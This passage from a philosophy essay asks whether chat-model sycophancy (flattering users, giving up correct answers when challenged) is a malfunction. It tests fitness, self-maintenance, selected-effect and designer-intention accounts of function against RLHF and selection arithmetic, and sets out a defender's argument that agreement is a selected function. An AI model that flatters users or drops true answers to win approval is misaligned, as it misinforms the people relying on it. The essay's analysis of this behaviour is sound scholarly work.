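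The evidence on adoption is mostly about what people say. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic model, but they did not have to pay for it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry claims, without giving figures, that companies, regulators and consumers all push AI systems towards obedience, to the point of making them "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) makes nearly the opposite claim, that deployment replaces models that predict the world badly with "competitors that track reality more faithfully".

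Which of these is right probably depends on whether users find out about mistakes. A programmer soon notices code that does not run, but someone whose chatbot wrongly assures them that they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Sycophancy was much more common in conversations about relationships and spirituality than in personal guidance overall, although these topics differ in other ways too.

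The effect on imitation is the least certain. Yang and colleagues suspect that small open models picked up some of their sycophancy from the larger models that wrote their training conversations. But developers presumably chose those larger models because they were capable, not because they flattered people. If so, sycophancy spreads through copying without making a model more likely to be copied.

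A standard result that Harris derives, the Price equation, helps to keep these processes apart. Let *z* be a model's rate of sycophancy, *f* its fitness and *f̄* the average fitness. Let *z*′ be the average rate among its successors. From one generation to the next, the average rate of sycophancy changes by

Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + E[(*f*/*f̄*)(*z*′ − *z*)].

The first term, a covariance, is positive if the more sycophantic models have higher fitness. The second is the average change in sycophancy from each model to its successor, weighted by the model's fitness. For example, two models might each have half the market, one sycophantic in 30% of its replies and the other in 10%. Users gradually switch to the more sycophantic model until it has 60% of the market, which raises the average rate from 20% to 22%. Each company then replaces its model with one that is half as sycophantic, and the average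 falls to 11%. Sycophancy became much rarer even though it helped a model win users. So a decline in sycophancy in some newer models does not show that sycophancy lowers fitness.

### How the fitness reply reverses

In biology, the appeal to fitness usually agrees with our ordinary judgments, because diseases tend to make it harder to survive or reproduce. With chat models the same reasoning may go the other way:

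1. If an effect typically contributes to the fitness of the things that produce it, then producing it is one of their functions and not a malfunction.
2. The fitness of a chat model consists in developers keeping it, people using it or later models copying it.
3. Sycophancy typically contributes to fitness in at least one of these senses, because users and markets reward flattery.
4. So sycophancy is a function of chat models and not a malfunction.

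A critic who uses fitness to explain why a nearly universal fault is still a fault could therefore end up defending the stronger version of the argument from prevalence. If the third premise is true, sycophancy passes the test that night vision failed, because it is both typical of chat models and helps them spread.

The argument above does not treat flattery as a model's strategy for spreading itself, so it is not affected by the objection that talk of fitness adds nothing to the fact that people like flattery. The objection is still a good reason to avoid talk of strategies. Boudry and Friederich make a similar complaint about dogs. Human taste already explains the floppy ears of cocker spaniels, so it adds nothing to describe the dogs' genes as cleverly manipulating breeders by making the dogs cute.

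### Rollbacks, lawsuits and lost trust

The third premise may be false over a longer period. Users who discover that a chatbot has been flattering them may leave, and some may sue. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a policy that does well for a while and then wipes out a whole lineage. All copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. Always completing the task gives each copy the best chance of leaving successors, but the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, although this lowers each copy's chance of leaving successors to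 68%.

What matters for long-run growth is how gains and losses multiply over successive releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that flattery gains a model 10% more users than an honest rival in nine releases out of ten. In the tenth, a scandal costs it a share *L* of its users. Its average growth relative to the rival, on a logarithmic scale, is

0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln(1 − *L*).

This is positive as long as *L* is below about 58%. If the scandal drives away 70% of users, the flattering model's user base shrinks by about 3.4% per release relative to its rival's in the long run, even though its expected gain in any single release is 2%. So rare but severe scandals could make sycophancy unfit. It is unclear whether any sycophancy scandal has yet driven away that large a share of a company's users.

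The penalties also have to fall on the right models. Lo and Zhao consider AI systems that give up some of their own growth to help people. If every AI lineage shares the resulting benefits, the helpful ones gain no advantage over the rest. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support accurately enough to the systems that helped them, for instance by restoring those systems first after a failure. The same applies to punishment. A successful lawsuit lowers the fitness of one company's model, but a user who concludes that all chatbots are flatterers may give up the honest ones as well, which does not favour honesty. Lo and Zhao add that telling good systems from bad takes effort while everyone may share the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others.

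Even if the long-run costs of sycophancy turn out to be high, they would be an awkward basis for the critic's argument. Whether a flattering model malfunctions would depend partly on liability law, so the same model might malfunction in one country and work properly in another. Similarly, carrying one copy of the sickle-cell gene raises fitness only where malaria is common, because it protects against the disease. But we can surely tell that a chat model is misinforming people without waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit.

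### Bulldogs and the choice of a goal

Breeders have selected bulldogs for flat faces because buyers like them. The skull is now so short that soft tissue crowds the airway, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe, especially in hot weather. By the reasoning above, the flat face is still functional, because it helps a bulldog reproduce. Breeders are unlikely to choose a bulldog with a long muzzle, even if it breathes well.

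Some people may accept this. A peacock's tail is also a burden, and biologists readily say that its function is to attract peahens. It is not obvious why buyers' taste should count for less than peahens' taste. But something can still be wrong with the bulldog. Its airway still has the function of letting air through, and the same short skull that attracts buyers makes it do this badly compared with the airways of other dogs or with what the animal needs.

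Similarly, flattery could be a function of a chat model and also cause the model's ability to give correct answers to malfunction. The first premise of the argument is therefore too strong. Contributing to fitness may be enough to make an effect a function, but the same effect could still be a failure of some other function.

Chat models are a harder case than bulldogs in one respect. A flat face restricts a bulldog's breathing whatever its buyers think, so it reduces the dog's chance of survival even where it helps the dog reproduce. If users never noticed a chat model's mistakes, however, false answers would not reduce its fitness, because it could spread just as well by giving them.

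Flattery, unlike a flat face in a dog, can also affect the judgement of the people choosing it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic models as fair or objective. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news article about Müller and colleagues' work, describes a related concern. Breeders of animals and plants selected traits that left their own control over reproduction intact, whereas selecting AI for cognitive ability may weaken that control. Darwin, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", but users who choose a flattering adviser may not be acting in their own interest.

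The natural response is to give up market success as the goal. Boorse's general definition ties function to "certain goals", so we can choose users' interests instead. Sycophancy then typically works against the goal, even if it sells well. But organisms tend to survive and reproduce whether or not anyone approves, while users' interests become a chat model's goal only if somebody adopts them as such. That person also has to decide which interests count, since a user may want comfort tonight and a better decision next month, and the sister in the earlier example has interests too.

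More than one party may also do the selecting. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, warn that even if a developer selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders, as was normal for dogs and crops. He may be right, but those breeders can have different goals.

Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their model learn what the environment rewards, which need not be what people ought to value. Critics of sycophancy object to this very difference, and fitness cannot measure it. Choosing users' interests as the goal addresses the objection but gives up Boorse's ambition of keeping values out.

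### Functions as self-maintenance

Organisational accounts of function try to find a goal that nobody has to choose. They start from the fact that an organism has to keep itself going or it will cease to exist. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) say that a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
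3. The system is differentiated, which means that it makes distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

A heart meets all three, since it keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body builds and maintains it along with many other organs that do other jobs. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat vaporises wax and draws in oxygen. But everything in the flame contributes to a single pattern, so Mossio and colleagues do not assign functions to its components. Their standard depends on how a system is currently organised, not on how common a condition is, so it seems able to handle epidemics, where a malfunction is widespread.

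An ordinary chat model seems to fail the second condition, because answering questions does not build or repair the network that produces the answers. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that training sets the network's parameters, which then stay fixed until someone trains it again. People also supply the hardware and electricity. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that organisms make themselves and so have goals of their own, while an algorithm's goals always come from outside.

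*A Matter of Time* (2026) stresses that a system can depend on materials from outside and still be autonomous, as long as it maintains the constraints that keep it in existence. A cow in a barn relies on the farmer for hay, but its own body uses the hay to grow and repair itself. A chat model has no comparable process that uses electricity to repair its network.

If no part of a chat model has a function in this sense, no part of it can malfunction. Neither sycophancy nor a fault that made the model produce only gibberish would be a malfunction. The organisational account therefore does not support the view that sycophancy in particular is normal.

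A defender could apply the account to a larger system of the company, its models and its customers. Flattery brings customers back, their fees pay for staff and servers, and the staff and servers keep the flattering model running. If so, sycophancy may meet all three conditions. The fees from one model also help to pay for the next. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to functions that cross generations, which might cover this case. But then the reversal returns, with the company's survival in place of the model's fitness. Whatever keeps the company in business would count as functional, and it is hard to see why an assistant should be judged by that standard.

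Some AI agents may come closer to maintaining themselves. *OpenLife* (2026) explores artificial life built from language-model agents, and its criterion for lifelike autonomy is that an agent's own activity contributes to its continued existence. An agent might, for example, have to earn the rent for its server by talking to people, and earn more when it flatters them. It would still not make its own chips or network, so it would meet the second condition only in part. But flattery would help keep this agent running more directly than it does for an ordinary chat model, so the case for calling its flattery functional would be stronger, even though the people it talked to would be no better informed.

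## The selected-effect account and what training selects for

On the selected-effect account, a trait's function depends on what earlier instances of the trait did and whether that explains why the trait is still here, whereas on the fitness-based reply it depends on what the trait contributes to fitness today. On the selected-effect account, then, whether sycophancy is a function of chat models depends on how developers trained them, not on how many models are sycophantic.

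### From Wright to Garson

The account grew out of a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats that article as the turning point of the debate. Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. For example, the function of hearts is to pump blood, since they are there because they pump blood and not because they make a sound.

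Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies (Garson's example). But a zebra must have its stripes before they can deter anything, so the effect seems to explain its own cause. The selected-effect account removes this puzzle by explaining the stripes by what they did for the zebras' ancestors. Flies bothered striped zebras less than plain ones, so striped zebras left more offspring, which is partly why there are striped zebras now. Wright, however, denied that the "because" in his account of function was shorthand for a claim about the past. Millikan objects that he never explains how a fact about the present could cause something else in the present.

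Her own definition, first published in 1984, is historical. Very roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists because they did F. A second clause covers things produced by a device that already has a function, which matters more for what designers intend. The definition applies to words and customs as well as organs. Karen Neander's 1991 definition is more biological. For her, a part's function is whatever such parts did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused selection to favour the genes for that part.

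Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes strong and weak versions of such definitions. On the strong version, a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over some alternative, so there must once have been organisms without it. On the weak version, which Buller prefers, the trait need only be hereditary and have helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce. If some step in making sperm is vital, and no mutation has ever produced an alternative to it, the step has a function only on the weak version.

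In 2017 Garson extended the account to things that do not reproduce, such as neurons. Some neurons outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions. The same goes for habits that an animal learns by trial and error. He defines a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait to reproduce or persist better than its rivals in a population.

Critics replied that soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, yet withstanding erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first answered that the members of a population must affect one another's chances, which rocks lying apart do not. The critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, grinding each other down. In 2024 Garson added that the members must affect one another by using some common resource. When two mice race for one pellet of food, the winner leaves the loser hungry,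 whereas rocks in a tumbler do not use up anything that other rocks need.

Even Garson's definition may not be strict enough. The channels of a river delta share the river's water, and a channel that carries more of it scours itself deeper and lasts longer, while its neighbours silt up. The definition seems to imply that a channel's function is to carry water and that a silted channel is malfunctioning, but geologists don't usually describe channels this way.

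### Why an epidemic makes no difference

On the selected-effect account, a trait's function depends on past selection, not on how often the trait performs it today. If everyone went blind tomorrow, their eyes would be malfunctioning, because they would still have the function of seeing, which is what selection favoured in our ancestors' eyes. The account therefore rejects the key premise of the argument from prevalence, that what is normal for a kind is not a malfunction in its members.

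The selected-effect account has to specify when the selection took place. If selection in the distant past were enough, the eyes of cave fish would still have the function of seeing, and ostriches' wings might have the function of flight. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, describe the usual remedy, which is to count only recent selection. Paul Griffiths, for example, counts selection over a period long enough for the trait to have started to degenerate if it had contributed nothing to fitness. The eyes of cave fish did degenerate, so on his view they have lost the function of seeing.

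The same reasoning applies to people who have lived blind in daylight for thousands of generations. Their eyes would have contributed nothing through sight in all that time, so seeing would eventually stop being the function of their eyes. The statistical account implies the same if it compares people over a long period, which some defenders of selected effects may find uncomfortable. But on the selected-effect account, the function ends because selection has stopped maintaining it, not because blind people have come to outnumber the rest.

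For chat models, the selected-effect account has the advantage of not requiring that most past models were steady. Holding on to a correct answer could be a function of a model even if the model usually failed to do so, as long as training kept the underlying disposition because of the times the model succeeded.

### Whether training is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection. Settings of a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that raise fitness do, so a setting's function is its role in reducing that error. They acknowledge that mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower error. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing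 it.

A more serious difference is that natural selection needs many organisms, while training can work on a single network. The standard procedure, gradient descent, changes each weight *w* by the rule

*w*(new) = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the error on the current examples, η is a small step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error would grow if *w* increased slightly. No rival network exists at any point. The procedure calculates which nearby setting would do better and moves towards it. This fails Garson's requirement of a population, and also the strong version's requirement that there be real alternatives. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe natural selection as a passive filter, which only blocks or lets through what organisms have already produced. Gradient descent is more than a filter, since it makes the changes as well.

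But gradient descent explains why a particular network has the weights it has. Natural selection explains why zebras in general have stripes, but Garson doubts that it explains why any particular zebra has them. Natural selection can also spread a useless gene because it sits beside a useful one on the same chromosome. Gradient descent doesn't do this with individual weights, because a weight that makes no difference to the error has a ∂*L*/∂*w* of zero, so the rule above leaves it unchanged. Training can still produce behaviours that don't reduce the error alongside ones that do, because each weight affects many behaviours.

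Garson argued that things that don't reproduce can have functions, because persistence explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction, just as well as reproduction does. The same argument supports counting gradient descent as a source of functions. A setting of the weights is there because it reduced the error, and it can still fail on a new question. If that argument works, requiring a population looks about as arbitrary as requiring reproduction did, although without the population requirement Garson would need another way to exclude the rocks.

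The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory avoids this difficulty. Williams (2025) applies it to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Shea looks for processes that stabilise a behaviour, including natural selection, learning from feedback, and the behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past. This does not require a population, so gradient descent counts as a stabilising process.

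Reinforcement learning is closer to selection in the ordinary sense. Gradient descent still changes the weights, but the model's replies to a prompt are now real variants, and the reward model's scores affect which kinds become more likely. The replies also compete, because a user normally gets only one reply to a question, so an agreeable reply takes an opportunity that a candid one could have had. These opportunities are arguably a common resource of the kind Garson requires. The model's disposition to reply in a certain way acquires the function, as with the infant's piercing cry.

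Developers can also select replies without any training. In one method that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the model writes several replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose 40% of a model's replies agree with the user, and these always score higher than the rest. With four replies, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.6⁴, so the user sees a reply that agrees with them about 87% of the time. This is a clear case of a passive filter, but it leaves the model's dispositions unchanged, so it cannot give them a function.

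Finally, developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one that performs best. The checkpoints are clearly a population whose members compete for a single release. But this choice can favour a trait only if the checkpoints differ in it. If they all flatter users equally, the choice gives flattery no function on the strong version, however much testers liked it.

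The checkpoints must also face the same conditions. In Buller's example, two people each try to lift a chair, but one chair is bolted to the floor. The person who succeeds may not be stronger. Similarly, a checkpoint that does well with raters who enjoy flattery has not beaten one that does badly with stricter raters.

### How far preference training can shift an answer

Preference training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It looks for the probabilities π that maximise

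(average reward) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is again the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best possible solution is the formula from the earlier discussion of RLHF, in a more common notation:

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *r* is the reward and *Z* again makes the probabilities add up to one. β is now the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means that training changes the model less.

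Suppose that a user has said something false and the model has two possible answers. The agreeable one starts with a probability of 0.4 and the candid one with 0.6. The agreeable answer earns 1 more point of reward, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(1/0.5), which is about 7.39:

(0.4 / 0.6) × 7.39 ≈ 4.93.

Odds of 4.93 to 1 mean a probability of about 0.83, so the model now usually gives an answer it used to give less than half the time. The probability of the agreeable answer would rise only to about 0.52 if β were 2, but above 0.999 if β were 0.1.

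The same arithmetic applies to competing bacteria. If one of two strains starts as 40% of a culture, and its continuous growth rate is higher than the other's by 1 per day, it makes up 83% of the culture after two days. In this simple case, training with a weaker penalty is like letting the bacteria grow for longer.

The example shows that a modest advantage in reward can make a minority habit dominant, even if nobody wanted that. The exact figure matters less, because real training only approximates the ideal solution. More importantly, the formula leaves out why the agreeable answer earned the extra point, which might have been because it agreed or because it was also warmer, longer or better written.

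### Selection for and selection of

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*, and illustrated the difference with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube, divided into levels by discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. It contains balls of several sizes, and all the smallest ones are green. If you shake the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because the balls got through by being small, and a large green one would have stuck at the top.

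In an example from Buller, the polar bears with the warmest coats also had the heaviest coats. But warmth helped them survive and weight did not, so the coat has the function of keeping the bear warm but not of being heavy.

To apply this to training, we can add a third answer, candid but warm, to the example above. In the table, the agreeable answer is always warm, β is still 0.5, and either warmth or agreement earns the extra point.

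| Answer | Before training | If warmth earns the point | If agreement earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable and warm | 40% | 76.3% | 83.1% |
| Candid and cold | 55% | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| Candid and warm | 5% | 9.5% | 1.4% |

The agreeable answer comes to dominate whether warmth or agreement earns the point, so its success doesn't show which one training selected for. The candid, warm answer does show this, because it becomes nearly twice as common if warmth earns the point and almost disappears if agreement does. Researchers can run a similar test on a real reward model by rewriting replies so that only their agreement with the user changes, and then comparing the scores.

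It also matters whether we mean the training of the reward model or of the chat model. Suppose we train a robot to pick out the balls that reach the bottom of Sober's toy, and it learns to pick green ones. Colour made no difference in the toy, but if we then use the robot to sort a new batch of balls, we will be selecting for green. In the same way, human raters might prefer certain answers only because they are helpful, while the reward model learns to score agreement because helpful answers often agree. Training the chat model on those scores would then select for agreement, even though agreement only accompanied helpfulness in the answers the raters chose.

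### Frogs, flies and approval

Even if we know a trait's history, we may be able to describe its function in more than one way. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which were mostly flies where its ancestors lived. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has failed if the function of snapping is to catch flies, but succeeded if it is to catch small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) cites Jerry Fodor's complaint that theories which explain meaning in terms of function face this kind of problem.

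According to Williams, Shea answers that snapping persisted because the things frogs caught were nutritious, not because they were small and dark, so swallowing a pellet is a failure. Neander favours the other description in a closely related case. Goldstein and Levinstein report that she takes the visual states that guide a toad's hunting to represent small, dark, moving objects, not flies. So people who agree about the history can still disagree about how to describe what it selected for.

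Sycophancy raises a similar question about what training selected for. When a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, we could say that its training selected for agreeing with the user, winning raters' approval, or being helpful. The model has clearly failed only under the last description.

Shea's test is harder to apply here because pellets never fed a frog, while agreeing with false claims has sometimes earned a model a high score. The case is more like that of a frog whose keeper gives it a fly whenever it swallows a pellet. "Winning approval" is too general a description of the function, even though all the rewarded replies did it. Every trait that natural selection favours contributes to fitness in some way, but we still say that the heart is for pumping blood, not for leaving descendants. Similarly, saying that a reply won approval doesn't explain what about the reply training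 favoured. A more specific answer may have to include several functions, since some replies won approval by being correct and others by agreeing.

Philosophers have so far applied selected effects to AI mainly to ask whether a model's words or internal states can be about the world. Williams mentions Patrick Butlin among those who have adapted theories of representation from living things to language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's immediate function of predicting the next token from the broader goals that prediction may serve. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their view, pretraining alone does not seem to give a model functions that concern the world, but RLHF may, because it trains the model to match its outputs to how things are.

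Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that has only been pretrained still succeeds when it continues "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because that is what people are most likely to write. A model trained with RLHF fails if it gives the same answer, because its training favoured answers partly for being true.

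If this is right, then dropping a correct answer about rice production is a failure too. But if the raters' preference for true answers gives a model the function of telling the truth, then any preference they have for agreeable answers should also give it the function of agreeing. Raters can also only reward what they believe is true, so if none of them had heard about Kraków, they would have kept rewarding "Warsaw".

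### The case for sycophancy as a selected effect

A defender of sycophancy's functional status can now argue as follows:

1. During preference training, models produced both agreeable and candid replies.
2. The agreeable replies often scored higher because they agreed.
3. Training therefore made the models more disposed to agree.
4. So agreeing with users is a function of that disposition.

This argument doesn't mention how common sycophancy is, so it would apply equally to a single sycophantic model.

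One reply is that agreement is only a by-product, so the second premise is false. The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied do not settle this, because the more agreeable answers may also have been warmer or better written. Cheng and colleagues' participants often thought that the flattering model was objective, which might suggest that they were rewarding apparent objectivity rather than agreement. But if the model seemed objective because it agreed with them, then agreement still caused the higher ratings. A trait can be selected because it causes others to make a mistake. A moth that looks like bark survives because birds mistake it for bark, and its colouring still has the function of hiding it.

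Another reply is that the reward model is at fault, because its function is to track good answers. Developers may want it to do that, but its training favoured settings that predicted people's ratings, so on the selected-effect account its function is to predict ratings. If the raters like agreement, a reward model that scores agreement highly is working properly. If it overestimates how much they like agreement, it is malfunctioning, but the chat model was still selected for agreement.

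Garson accepts similar results in biology. Selection within one person's body might give an antibody the function of attacking healthy tissue, even though its evolved function is to attack foreign particles. Harriet Fagerberg objects that this gives one trait conflicting functions. Garson replies that such conflicts are an interesting consequence of his theory, and that the traditional theory allows them too. In water striders, for example, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection among groups opposes it. If Garson is right, agreeing with a false claim could be a function of one disposition that training favoured, and also a failure to answer correctly, which training favoured too.

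The strongest reply is that much sycophancy came before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found. One of their models, SmolLM3, dropped fewer correct answers after every stage of training, so that training does not seem to have selected for caving. In OLMo 3, caving became rarer and then more common again over the last two stages. Caving might therefore be a leftover in SmolLM3 and partly a selected effect in OLMo 3.

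A trait can acquire a function after it first appears. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) uses the example of Play-Doh, which started as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children played with it. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly. Pretraining may produce a tendency to agree as a by-product of predicting text in which people often agree, and preference training may then strengthen that tendency because agreement scores well. To show that this happened, it is not enough to show that the tendency survived preference training, since training may simply have failed to remove it.

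Sycophancy is therefore plausibly a selected effect where preference data favour agreement and training demonstrably increases sycophancy. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest that this can happen, but the case is weak for chat models in general.

### Selected but harmful

Some selected effects are bad for the organism. The standard example, which Buller describes, is a fruit fly gene called the segregation distorter. When a male has one copy of an ordinary gene, about half his sperm carry it, but one copy of the segregation distorter ends up in 95–99% of his working sperm because it disables the sperm that carry the other version. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed.

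Disrupting sperm explains why the segregation distorter gene survives, so on a simple selected-effect account it is the gene's function. But biologists do not usually call it a function. To exclude such cases, Godfrey-Smith requires that a trait also contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it, and Buller adopts this requirement in his statement of the strong version. The segregation distorter does not meet it because it spreads while reducing the fly's fitness.

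Sycophancy looks similar. Preference training typically scores one reply at a time, raising the probability of agreeable replies and lowering that of candid ones. This harms the assistant as a whole, by making it less reliable, and the people who rely on it for months. A critic could therefore accept that training selected for agreement and still deny that agreement is a function.

But this works only if the larger system does worse by the standard that decides whether it survives. In the example with two answers, the whole model does better by the standard of its training as it becomes more agreeable, because its average reward, relative to the candid answer's, rises from 0.4 to 0.83. The comparison with the fruit fly fits better when sycophancy gets a model withdrawn, as happened with the GPT-4o update. If flattery harms only users, the model is unlike the fly, since users are not part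 of the model. The critic would then have to treat the user and the assistant as one system and explain why its success consists in the user being well informed.

### Whether selected functions can fail

The selected-effect account has some strange consequences because it depends on history. Millikan imagines an exact double of you, created by a cosmic accident. The thing in its chest pumps blood but does not have the function of doing so, because it is not a copy of anything. She accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. By the same reasoning, if someone set a network's weights at random and happened to match a trained model exactly, only the trained model could malfunction. Such a match is too improbable to be a practical worry.

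A more worrying problem is that outsiders rarely know how a commercial model was trained. García-Valdecasas and Deacon mention a familiar objection that if functions depend on past selection, it is hard to explain how William Harvey could have discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. The natural answer is that what a healthy heart does now is good evidence of what selection favoured. A chat model's present behaviour is weaker evidence, because developers change what they reward from one stage of training to the next. We might therefore see a model repeatedly give way to users and still be unable to tell whether it was malfunctioning.

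García-Valdecasas and Deacon also complain that benefit to the organism is irrelevant under this account. A critic of sycophancy might make a similar complaint about benefit to the user. Defenders can reply that function and benefit differ, but this limits what we can learn from the account about whether a model is any good.

Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, attacks what many people see as the account's main advantage, its ability to explain how a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. He argues, roughly, that selection favoured hearts that could pump, so only hearts that can pump belong to the type with the right history. A heart that can't pump therefore doesn't have the function of pumping, and cannot fail to perform it. If this is right, nothing can malfunction with respect to its selected function, and the account loses its answer to the epidemic objection.

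*Malfunction Defended* concedes that the account needs adjusting and proposes two conditions that a trait must meet to belong to a functional kind. Millikan's definition suggests another solution, which is to decide membership by descent rather than present ability. A defective heart belongs with working hearts because it comes from the same line of copies.

Davies's objection is easier to answer for a trained network than for a heart. The weights that produce a wrong answer about rice are the ones training kept, so they certainly have the right history, but it is less clear what training kept them for. A model that switches from China to India because the user objected has malfunctioned if training favoured giving correct answers and sticking to them, but it has done exactly what training selected for if training favoured giving correct answers only until somebody objects.

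## What designers and users intend

We can tell that a kettle is for boiling water without knowing the history of kettles, because that is what people make and use them for. People also make and use chat models, so an obvious way to find out whether sycophancy is a malfunction is to ask what makers and users intend the models to do.

Philosophers disagree about whose intentions determine an artefact's function, and some think that no one's do. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) lists the main options for what the function may depend on: the designers' intentions, the users' practices and goals, the artefact's causal role in a larger system, or its history of selection and use.

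On the simplest view, a thing's function is whatever its designers mean it to do. A failing is then still a failing however common it is, even if no member of the kind has ever been free of it. Most powered aeroplanes of the nineteenth century never got properly off the ground, but nobody concludes that staying on the ground was their normal function. In biology, it was hard to explain how an organ could be supposed to work if it had never worked in any member of the species. With artefacts, the designer's intention can explain this. If developers mean their assistants to give accurate answers, an assistant that gives up a correct answer to please the user has failed, even if every assistant so far has done the same.

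The simple view gives designers' intentions too much weight. Someone who builds a perpetual motion machine sincerely intends it to run for ever, but it seems odd to say that running for ever is its function and that it has broken down when it stops. The more developed accounts are attempts to explain when an intention is enough to give a thing a function.

### Functions that a product takes from its maker

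Millikan, whose selected-effect account explains functions by past selection, brings in designers' intentions through what she calls relational functions. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains these with Millikan's example of a chameleon. If the chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, then it is supposed to turn green on a green leaf. It is also supposed to match a colour that no chameleon has ever sat on, although selection never favoured that particular result.

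An assistant could have the same kind of function. If it is supposed to give answers that match the facts, it was supposed to say "China" when the user asked about rice, even if no designer ever thought about rice. A sycophantic model matches its answers to the user's opinions instead.

To say that this is a mistake, we need to know which kind of matching the assistant is for. Millikan's answer is that a product can derive its functions from whatever produced it. On Roloff's reconstruction, a product has an effect as a derived function if three conditions hold:

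1. Its producer has the function of making the product and also the function of bringing about the effect.
2. The producer brings about the effect by first making the product.
3. The producer made this product in roughly the way that normally explains how it makes such things.

In Roloff's main example, a mechanism in a bee produces a dance, the dance sends other bees southeast, and those bees bring back nectar. The dance therefore has the functions of sending bees southeast and of bringing in nectar.

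Millikan thinks intentions have the function of bringing about what people intend, so an artefact derives its function from its maker's intention. If developers build an assistant intending to inform people, then informing people is a derived function of the assistant, and misinforming them is a failure.

Not everything the makers of an AI assistant want is a function of the assistant. A company might start building a model to stop its best engineers from leaving. The work of building the model achieves this, not the finished model, so keeping engineers is not one of the model's functions. Revenue, however, comes from people using the product. If the makers intend to earn money this way, then earning money is a function of the assistant, as bringing in nectar is a function of a honeybee's dance.

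A flattering answer that keeps a customer may therefore succeed at earning money while failing to be useful. But it may not earn the money in the way its makers intended. Suppose a bee's faulty dance sends other bees to an empty meadow, and they happen to pass some flowers on the way. The hive gets its nectar, but only by luck. Revenue from misinformed customers is similar if the makers meant to earn it by giving useful answers, but not if they meant to earn it by flattery.

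The condition about how the producer made the product is hard to apply to trained networks. Roloff says only that the process must approximate the normal one "in some undefined degree". Engineers normally get what they intend by working out how to build it, whereas developers of chat models set up a training procedure and see what it produces. If training went badly enough wrong, the model might have no derived functions and so could not malfunction, which would be a strange conclusion to reach about the worst-trained models. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't raise this problem, since training usually produces something close to the assistant that its developers wanted.

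### Use plans

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, use the term "use plan" for a way of using an object, and think that designers design these plans as well as the objects. The use plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. Roughly, an object has a function relative to a use plan if people believe, with good reason, that the object can do something that makes the plan work, and if the designer has passed the plan on to users. A perpetual motion machine fails this test because nobody has good reason to think it can run for ever.

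One use plan for an assistant is to ask a question, challenge the answer if it looks doubtful, and rely on it if the model stands by it. This works only if the model's reaction to a challenge depends on the facts. If sycophancy makes the model give way to everyone, the user learns nothing from challenging it, and the plan fails.

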